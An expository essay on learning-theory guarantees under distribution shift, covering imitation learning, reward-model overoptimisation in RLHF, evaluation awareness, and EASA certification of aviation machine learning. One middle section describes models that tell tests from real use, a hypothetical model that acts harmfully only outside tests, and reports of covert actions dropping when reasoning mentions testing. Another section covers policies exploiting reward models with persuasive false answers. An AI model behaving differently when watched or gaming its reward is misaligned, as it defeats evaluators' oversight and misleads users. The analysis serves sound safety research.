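For a controller with 352 bits to set, about 198,000 recorded runs are enough to guarantee a success rate within one percentage point of the expert's. The number of runs required does not depend on how long each run is.

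The result requires the class to contain the expert's exact rule. A linear controller could hardly reproduce a human kart driver exactly, which may be why more laps did not help. The controller must also use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If each step has its own parameters, $\ln|\Pi|$ grows with $T$, and the squared growth returns when every step can earn a reward. Squared growth can also return if the expert acts partly at random.

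Steering by a continuous angle is harder, because the learner never matches the expert's angle exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the run. This can happen even when disturbances die out by themselves, if the learned controller is smooth and has no randomness that depends on the situation. Errors stay limited if the expert's runs are spread widely enough, and planning several actions at a time also helped in experiments. Robotics researchers also still use data from the learner's own runs, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes DAgger as a standard method.

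Language models can show a similar effect. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a table of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. To separate the effect of past mistakes from the effect of text length, they inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier answers. The more wrong totals the record contained, the less accurate the next step became. Larger models were also affected, but models that reasoned before answering largely were not. For models that show this effect, an error rate measured on separate single steps underestimates the error rate per step in long tasks.

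### Predictions that change what they predict

A model can also change its data through the way people react to it. This is called performative prediction when the model's use influences the outcomes it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts loan defaults. If the bank charges risky customers higher interest, the higher payments may cause defaults. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes $D(\theta)$ for the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. The error that matters is then the model's error on $D(\theta)$, not on data from before its release. If the airport reduced its manual inspections because it had a runway classifier, obstacles would stay on the runway longer and images of a blocked runway would become more common. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026)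 proves generalisation bounds for such cases. In its worst case, people in the sample react in ways that confirm the predictions while the wider population does the opposite, so a low empirical error is misleading. The paper also finds that the more a model changes the world, the less its developers can learn from the data.

### An accurate reward model and a bad policy

Training can shift the distribution. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, is trained to predict which answers they prefer. Developers then adjust the language model's policy, the rule by which it chooses answers, to get high scores from the reward model. As the policy changes, the reward model is used to score answers from a different policy than the one that produced its training data.

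To see how this can go wrong, suppose a language model gives three kinds of answer and the reward model scores two of them correctly.

| Kind of answer | Share before optimisation | True value | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Persuasive but false | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The reward model is wrong on one answer in 1,000, so it would usually pass a test on 299 fresh cases, like the classifier that fails at night. But the policy with the highest score always gives the persuasive false answer, so optimisation lowers the true value from 0.54 to 0.

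Weaker optimisation can still help. In best-of-$N$ sampling, the language model writes $N$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest score.

| $N$ | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

As $N$ grows, the score keeps rising, but the true value falls once the $N$ answers are likely to include a false one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that the loss from best-of-$N$ sampling can grow roughly as $\sqrt{N}\,s$, where $s^2$ is the reward model's average squared error on the original policy's answers. They also found that accuracy on school mathematics problems first rose with $N$ and then fell.

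More comparisons do not always solve the problem. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) describe cases where the estimated reward converges to the true one, by a measure that depends on which answers people compared. Yet the policy that maximises the estimated reward falls short of the best policy's true reward by at least 0.1 on average, at every sample size above one. This can happen because an answer that rarely appears in the comparisons may get a high estimated reward by chance, and the policy then selects it.

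### When a low reward error is enough

Low error is enough if the new policy stays close enough to the old one. Let the density ratio $w(y)$ be how many times as often the new policy gives an answer $y$ as the old one does, and let $C$ be the average of $w(y)^2$ over the old policy's answers. The same quantity determined how much extra data importance weighting needs. Suppose the developer picks the policy with the highest average score among those with $C$ below some limit.

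1. For any policy within the limit, the average score differs from the average true value by at most $\sqrt{C s^2}$. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product by the two average squares.
2. The truly best policy within the limit therefore has a score at most $\sqrt{C s^2}$ below its true value.
3. The chosen policy scores at least as high, and its true value is at most $\sqrt{C s^2}$ below its score.

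The chosen policy is therefore at most $2\sqrt{C s^2}$ worse than the best one within the limit $C$. In the example, $s^2$ is 0.001 and a policy that always gives good answers has a $C$ of 10, so a limit of 10 allows that policy and keeps the chosen one within 0.2 of the best. The highest-scoring policy within that limit gives the false answer about 2% of the time and has a true value of 0.88. A policy that always gives the false answer has a $C$ of 1,000, and a limit high enough to allow it makes the bound at least 2, which is vacuous.

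Huang and colleagues show that a loss of this order is unavoidable. For any method and any limit of at least 16 that some policy can reach, some case has a loss of at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C s^2}$. If $s^2$ falls in proportion to the number of comparisons, a policy with a hundred times the $C$ needs a hundred times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. The developer can calculate $C$ for a proposed policy but can estimate $s^2$ only if people can judge the true value of the answers.

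Developers usually limit a different quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old policies. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are not extremely rare. A policy can then raise its average score to any level by occasionally giving answers that the reward model vastly overrates. This hardly changes the KL divergence, and the true value stays about where it started. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise the true value without limit. Two open reward models seemed to have light tails, but Kwa and colleagues think that errors in practice probably depend on the true value.

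Another remedy, similar to DAgger, is to retrain the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this, giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the new policy's answers, and improved results in summarisation and chatbot tasks. But weighting cannot help with answers that the old policy never gave, because the data contain no comparisons of them.

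### Models that can tell a test from real use

A test-set bound assumes that test cases and real cases come from the same distribution. That assumption fails if something in the input reveals whether it is a test. A model's behaviour may depend on that difference, even if the model is a single fixed function. This is like the network trained on photos with a red pixel and then given only photos with a yellow one, except that here the red pixel is whatever marks an input as a test.

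Suppose a model treats 90% of test inputs and 10% of real inputs as tests, and acts harmfully whenever it treats an input as real. Its harm rate is 10% in tests and 90% in use. Tests can miss a rare failure even if the model recognises far fewer real inputs. For example, if 1% of real conversations contain a detail that never occurs in tests, a model that acts harmfully only when it sees that detail would pass a test of any size.

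Researchers measure recognition by showing models transcripts and asking whether they come from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) summarises a study by Needham and colleagues, who used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best of nine leading models reached an AUC of 0.83, where guessing would give 0.5, and of 0.95 for transcripts in which a model worked as an agent. *EvalDetectBench* also finds that the result depends on how the question is worded and which model wrote the transcript. A low score may therefore reflect the wording of the question rather than an inability to recognise tests.

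Researchers can examine a model's internal activity instead of asking it whether it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared the internal activity of six models on 200 prompts from real users and 200 from tests. In every model, a linear classifier could use this activity to distinguish the two kinds of prompt, and further training on example answers made them easier to separate. This does not prove that the models use the distinction, since test prompts may differ in style or subject. But there is some evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), models in tests for scheming took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned a possible test, and removing such reasoning could increase covert actions.

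One remedy is to compare tests with real use, or to build tests from real use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, used recordings of a coding agent at work inside the institute. The researchers placed real tasks in real working environments, so they could separate signs of a test in the task itself from signs in its surroundings. More realistic surroundings may not be enough. Many dangerous acts are possible only in high-stakes tasks that models are probably not yet given, so the task alone can suggest to a model that it is being tested.

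The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety tests with real use by how often the language model Beam mentions being tested. The rates were similar except in a test of attempts to bypass its safeguards. The report adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so similar rates do not show that a test is realistic, although the comparison can expose an unrealistic one.

### Average error and catastrophic acts

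Even with perfectly realistic tests, a bound on average error does not rule out a rare catastrophe. As Skalse notes, PAC learning requires only low error, so a learner can satisfy it without finding the correct rule. The remaining mistakes can be of any kind. If one catastrophe does as much harm as a million ordinary mistakes, then one catastrophe per million cases does as much harm as an ordinary mistake in every case.

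For an act that must never happen, the relevant quantity is the probability that it happens at least once while the model is in use. If the model handles $N$ requests and each has a probability $q$ of a catastrophic act, that probability is at most $Nq$. To keep this bound to 1%, $q$ must be at most $0.01/N$. By the zero-failure rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes about $300N$ tests without a catastrophe, which is 300 times as many requests as the model will ever handle.

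Defenders of statistical evidence can answer that this objection applies only to averages. A developer can define errors as catastrophic acts and bound their probability directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, also says that safety-critical uses may need more than good average results. It cites new training methods that aim to keep the probability of a harmful answer below a chosen threshold.

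Testers can also concentrate on dangerous situations. Suppose a model will handle a million requests, so $q$ can be at most one in 100 million. If a catastrophe is possible in only one request in 10,000, for example because the model otherwise has no access to critical systems, the probability of catastrophe within those requests can be as high as one in 10,000. Showing that it is no higher takes about 30,000 tests of such situations instead of 300 million ordinary ones. Forecasting from the most dangerous test queries, as Jones and colleagues do, could reduce the number further, but without a $\delta$.

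I find this answer convincing where engineers can list the dangerous situations and enforce the limits on access. The 30,000 tests must still look like real use to the model, and all of them are high-stakes tasks, which the UK institute expects to be hardest to disguise.

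## What safety standards ask for

The 30,000 tests of dangerous situations from the last section help a developer only if a regulator accepts them as evidence. For European aviation, that regulator is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which explicitly asks for a statistical bound in its guidance. A runway classifier is a realistic case for this guidance, since Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists detecting foreign objects on runways among the uses of machine learning in aviation.

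### The bound in objective LM-04

EASA's concept paper of March 2024 (Issue 2) sets objectives for companies seeking approval. Objective LM-04, a single sentence, asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds". As an example, EASA gives the simplified VC formula that produced the figure of 1.4 million images for the runway.

It then states that for large models such as neural networks, the bounds are often too loose "without an unreasonable amount of training data". It does not rule out that sharper bounds will become usable, and mentions compressing the model as one way to get them. Until then, applicants can compute a bound from the test set. This bound doesn't depend on the model's complexity, but it requires a large test set in addition to the training data.

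Much of this comes from a 2020 report by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops neural networks for aircraft. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) cites the report for the use of statistical learning theory, the finding about large models and a method of checking data. The paper also cites a second joint report from 2021. In 2022, the US Federal Aviation Administration published a study with Daedalean that empirically evaluated the performance of a neural network for landing guidance.

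LM-04 does not specify how small the bound has to be, so even a vacuous bound would satisfy its literal wording. Two other objectives give applicants some incentive to provide a tighter bound. LM-09 asks them to use the measured test performance in the safety assessment and to explain any divergence from the figures given for LM-04. LM-14 asks them to verify the promised bound on the test set.

The loosest bounds always pass the check in LM-14, because no test result can contradict a bound that allows an error of 100%. If the applicant's bound was calculated from the test set, checking it against the same images adds nothing, and an independent check would need a second test set. EASA does recognise the related problem of reusing a test set, and warns that changing the data or the training after a test may invalidate the set.

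The formula also omits the assumption that matters most under a shift, which is that training and operating data follow the same distribution. EASA describes the training set as a sample from the input space, the set of all possible inputs. This description doesn't specify a probability distribution over those inputs, which the theorem requires. In the formula, the out-of-sample error is the expected error in operation, so the guarantee on the gap between in-sample and out-of-sample error holds only if the two distributions match. The applicant has to support that assumption with evidence about the data.

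### What counts as representative data

That evidence falls under objective DM-07, on verifying the data. The guidance lists several ways for applicants to show that their data are representative and complete, but states that some of the simplest will not work for images because, for example, nobody can list every possible background.

One method from the 2020 report is a distribution discriminator, a function that takes a set of images and returns the probability that the set is in-distribution. It has to give a high probability to in-distribution sets and a low one to all others. Applicants can test it without labels.

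The method's result depends on which sets the applicant uses as examples of "in-distribution". If the sets are sampled from an operation with 20% night landings, a good discriminator will reject the runway archive, just as 30 images were enough for a monitor to detect the change in brightness. The archive will pass if the sets are sampled from the archive itself. The applicant's access to operating images before release therefore limits how well the method works.

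A second method measures how similar the training and test sets are, sample by sample. This can reveal a careless split, but two random halves of one archive will look alike no matter how much the archive differs from the operating data.

For safety-related systems, EASA also requires the test set to be independent, which it explains as sharing no data point with the training or validation set. This is weaker than the independence that the theorems assume. Two successive video frames from one landing are different data points, so the rule allows one in the training set and the other in the test set. A classifier that had memorised that landing would then do well on the test. Splitting the data by landing, or better, by airport, would avoid this.

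The guidance is more useful where it names specific sources of error, such as different cameras in development and operation, data from a single source, the choice of samples, and human labelling mistakes. Any of these could produce the failures in the runway example, and an engineer can check for each.

### Trials on three aviation tasks

EASA left several of these methods to a two-year research project called MLEAP, short for Machine Learning Application Approval, run by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) describes three tasks:

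| Task | Target |
|---|---|
| Transcribe air traffic controllers' speech | At most 10% of words wrong, whatever the accent, noise or speed |
| Find damage on aircraft in photographs | 95% accuracy |
| Avoid collisions between drones and other aircraft (ACAS Xu) | Reproduce existing lookup tables completely |

The project reviewed the kinds of generalisation bound and their limits, and updated a classification of them from the 2020 report by EASA and Daedalean. *MLEAP Final Report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues) also warns against misreading bounds based on the size of a network's weights, because some of these measures correlate negatively with generalisation. An applicant who picked the network with the best bound might therefore pick the one that generalises worse. This agrees with Nagarajan and Kolter's finding that such bounds can grow while the test error falls.

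For the first two targets, testing is a practical alternative. If each photograph counts as one right or wrong answer, 59 photographs without a mistake are enough to support 95% accuracy with 95% confidence. A model with a true error of 4% would rarely pass that test. With about 2,700 photographs and a suitable number of permitted mistakes, it would pass about 80% of the time. The photographs would have to show different aircraft, because ten pictures of one dent are not ten independent cases. Speech samples would have to vary in controller and accent as well as in words.

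Representativeness proved harder to measure. Galibert and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that influence whether data are complete and representative. They hoped to find methods that would isolate each factor, but no method they tested isolated even a few. All the methods needed careful expert interpretation, and the trials on speech gave no helpful results. Still, the researchers found the methods useful for organising an assessment and dismissed only a few of them.

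LM-04 has an exact formula but depends on a property of the data, covered by DM-07, that experts so far have to judge.

### What the later drafts keep

Concept papers are not binding, but the terms of reference in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* make Issue 2 the basis of its rulemaking. EASA published the first result, a notice of proposed amendment (NPA 2025-07), on 10 November 2025. It presents the notice as aviation's response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

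In Halldale's aviation trade article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the proposal will require organisations to define each system's operational domain and ensure that training, validation and test data accurately represent its operating conditions. The data sets must be independent of each other, and systems may not continue learning while in service. Organisations will also have to monitor performance in service and detect deviations.

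*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the public comment period on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will adapt the general standards to individual areas of aviation. The rulemaking also covers aerodromes, so the developer of a runway classifier does not yet know the exact requirements.

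EASA released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. This issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge) and advanced automation, which does not require a person to be present (EASA, 2026). Comments were due by 12 August.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), reports that proposed Issue 3 also splits LM-04 into two objectives. S-LM-06 concerns bounds given in advance, and SU-LM-14 concerns bounds established afterwards. The split makes sense because, for a large network, theory gives a usable sample size for the final test but not for the training set.

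Reinforcement learning makes representative data harder to define, because the trained model influences which situations it meets, as the self-driving runway vehicle did.

EASA has also responded to weak evidence by restricting what it will approve. Issue 2 limits unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data, to the least critical functions it covers, and gives the difficulty of satisfying LM-04 and LM-14 as a main reason. NPA 2025-07 initially limits how critical any AI system may be. Such limits reduce the harm if the bound turns out to be wrong, although they do not improve the bound itself.

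### From an error bound to a hazard rate

Aviation engineers assess safety by estimating how often a dangerous situation, or hazard, will arise. For conventional software, they mostly rely on a strict development process instead of a failure rate. Such a process works less well for a learned model, which may be built exactly as planned and still be wrong on a known share of its inputs. A 2020 proposal is therefore to use generalisation bounds when calculating hazard rates.

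The best argument for this is that the model is only one of several safeguards. Suppose that something blocks the runway on one landing in 100,000, the classifier misses at most one obstacle in 1,000, and pilots overlook one in 100. If these events are independent, the rate of landings on a blocked runway that nobody noticed is at most

$$10^{-5}\times10^{-3}\times10^{-2}=10^{-10}$$

per landing. Proving such a rate for the whole system by testing would take about 30 billion landings without a failure. But the classifier's part of the claim needs only 2,995 images of blocked runways without a miss. The airport's records and simulator trials with pilots can supply the other two numbers. A bound that is far too weak for a direct claim of $10^{-10}$ thus becomes useful as part of a longer argument.

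The 95% confidence level causes a problem. If there were a 5% chance that the limit on the classifier was wrong, and the classifier then missed every obstacle, that possibility alone would contribute $5\times10^{-9}$, or fifty times the calculated rate. This reading of delta is rough, because the 95% describes the testing procedure. In any case, lowering delta to one in a million fixes the problem and raises the requirement only from 2,995 images to about 13,800.

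A shift raises the hazard rate much more. The classifier that fails at night misses one obstacle in 1,000 when obstacles appear in the archive's mix of day and night, so the limit is correct for archive images. In operation, the classifier misses 20% of obstacles. The hazard rate is then $2\times10^{-8}$, 200 times the calculated rate, and no reduction in delta would reveal this.

Pilots also see less in the dark. Suppose they notice every obstacle by day but overlook 5% at night, which is still 1% overall. Their failures now coincide with the classifier's, so both miss the obstacle on 1% of landings where there is one. The classifier therefore adds no protection, and the hazard rate is $10^{-7}$, a thousand times the calculated rate.

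The applicant can correct the calculation by doing it separately for day and night and adding the results. Each condition needs a bound on the classifier's misses, an estimate of the pilots' misses and a frequency. The proposal seems sound if the applicant can supply all of these. If not, the hazard rate may look precise but depend on an unstated assumption that the test data had the right mix of day and night.

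### Conditions without frequencies

An operational design domain (ODD) lists the permitted conditions but not how often each occurs. An ODD for the runway might include day and night landings in clear weather. The archive satisfies it, and so does an airport with 20% night landings or one that operates only at night. The error rate of the classifier that fails at night could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100% within this ODD.

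The ODD is increasingly important in EASA's approach. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 3, EASA calls it a "proxy" for tracing a system's behaviour back to written requirements. An engineer who cannot trace an output to a rule can at least establish that the input was within the declared conditions. This helps determine whether the system should have been operating, but does not show how often it is wrong.

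EASA also does not prescribe how to meet its objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) therefore proposes deriving the ODD step by step from a description of how people will use the system. This could be a good time to record expected frequencies too, because the description must cover when and where the system will operate.

The alternative is to define the application domain statistically from the start, as the audit catalogue of TÜV AUSTRIA (2025), a certification company, does. Under the catalogue, the model must meet minimum performance requirements that depend on the risk, and it is tested on independently sampled data. This is much closer to what a test-set bound requires, because the domain definition specifies which population the sample should come from.

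Defenders of the ODD can reply that nobody knows next year's distribution, but engineers can list conditions and monitor whether the system stays within them. For example, an airport may gain a night cargo service after approval, and an approval that rested on exactly 20% night landings would then need revising.

However, an applicant doesn't need an exact forecast. Suppose the training images are half day and half night, and only the mix will change. Neither condition can be more than twice as common in operation as in training, whatever the airport's schedule. By the weight-ratio theorem, about 200,000 images are enough to guarantee an error of at most 1% for any mix, provided the classifier fits them all. If the training set exactly matched a known mix, 91,000 would be enough.

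The word "representative" therefore covers two needs. If the future mix of conditions is unknown, a training set with plenty of images from every condition is better than one that copies last year's traffic. To estimate the overall error under a particular mix, the applicant needs data in which conditions occur as often as they do in that mix, or has to correct for the difference. A standard that calls only for representative data does not specify which need the data should meet.

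Representing every condition equally takes a very large number of images when there are many conditions. With 1,024 combinations of conditions in equal shares, the same calculation gives about 183 million training images. The calculation also does not account for changes within a condition, such as a new kind of obstacle.

Proposed Issue 3 may make the frequencies of operating conditions more important. According to the blog post, a system that makes operations safer overall could qualify for a less demanding assurance level, except where failure would be most catastrophic. Whether a system makes operations safer overall depends on how often each condition occurs. For example, suppose a classifier prevents 10 accidents per million day landings but causes 30 per million night landings. It prevents more accidents than it causes only if fewer than a quarter of landings are at night. The system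 could therefore reduce accidents at one airport and increase them at another with the same ODD.

The draft also describes shadow operation, which could supply the missing numbers. The system runs alongside the existing process without influencing it, and the applicant records real inputs. At 1,000 landings a day, the applicant could collect 18,400 images in less than three weeks, which is enough to estimate the share of night landings to within one percentage point. The estimate would apply only to those weeks, and the recordings would not show how people behave once they start to rely on the system.

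### Checking every input

For some systems, an applicant can avoid using any frequencies. The DLR paper studies networks that replace large lookup tables for collision avoidance. Each table gives the correct advice for every combination of a limited set of input values, such as distances and speeds. The developer trains a network on the table, runs it on every entry and stores the entries it gets wrong in a second, smaller table. In operation, the system checks the smaller table first and uses the network's answer only if the input is not there. The network and the smaller table together form a "Safety Net".

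This was practical for open-source versions of two collision-avoidance systems:

| | HCAS (horizontal) | VCAS (vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| Entries to reproduce | 2.2 million | 36 million |
| Share the network gets right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Combined size of network and small table | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The original lookup table would take up 4 GiB. The combined system matches it on every entry by construction, and a worse network only makes the small table larger.

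*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* argues that this meets LM-04 by guaranteeing zero error instead of giving a probability. The argument is convincing within its limits. The guarantee also holds if the frequencies of the entries shift, because a system with no errors on any entry has none under any distribution over those entries. The paper's comparison with statistical bounds does not bring out this advantage.

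The guarantee applies only to the points in the table. Real distances and speeds fall between those points, and the original table may contain bad advice, so each of these problems needs a separate argument. The open-source versions are also simplified. A full version of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states in each part of the system, although a computer could check them all.

However, even a runway camera's ten measurements have far too many combinations to check, and nobody has a table of correct answers for them.

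### How other standards justify the amount of data

Outside aviation, the main standards also ask developers to justify their data without prescribing a formula for the amount.

Under AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety arguments about machine learning, developers set and justify requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of their data. A developer checking for balance would notice the ten night images among 10,000 in the runway archive, but would still have to argue how many night images would be enough.

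Under the 2024 road-vehicle specification ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive data requirements from the system's safety requirements and analyse how faults in the data could lead to hazards. For a runway classifier, they could start from an accident at night and identify which images would have been needed to prevent it. This is a good way to find conditions missing from the data, and it could show that more night images are needed. It does not give a failure probability, so developers cannot use it to decide when they have collected enough.

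Article 10 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems in general. It requires data sets to be relevant and sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. They must also have appropriate statistical properties and reflect the setting in which people will use the system. Developers must assess whether they have enough suitable data, but the article does not define "enough". It still gives a regulator grounds to object to the runway archive, because an archive with 0.1% night images poorly reflects an airport with 20% night landings. In aviation, these requirements are due to take effect through EASA's own rules.

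US guidance on medical devices comes closest to ordinary statistics. In 2021, the Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles stating that training and test data should represent the intended patient population and include enough patients for the results to generalize to it. Draft guidance from 2025 adds that manufacturers should report performance with confidence intervals and for relevant subgroups of patients. A manufacturer can therefore justify the size of a test set by the precision it needs in each subgroup, much as the runway developer did for day and night.

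This approach still depends on counting the right unit. For the tumour model, a confidence interval calculated from image patches instead of hospitals would have been very narrow and would not have predicted the drop in accuracy at the next hospital.
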